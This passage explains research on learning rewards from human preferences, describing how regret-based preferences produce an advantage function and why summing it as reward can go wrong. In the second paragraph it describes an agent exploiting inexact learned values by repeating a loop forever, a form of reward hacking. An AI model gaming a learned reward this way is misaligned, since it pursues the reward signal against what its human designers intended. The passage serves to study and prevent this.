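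Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) why the standard method often works despite this mismatch. If people choose by regret, the program learns something close to an advantage, measured against the best policy instead of the agent's current one. The best action in each state is worth 0 and every other action is worth less. An agent that treats these values as rewards and adds them up will still find the best policy if the values are exact.

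Learned values are never exact, though. If the values around a loop add up to slightly more than 0, the agent can gain by repeating the loop forever, as in Knox and Stone's positive circuits. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent take the action with the highest learned value at each step, without adding up future values. A TAMER agent uses its human reward model in the same way.
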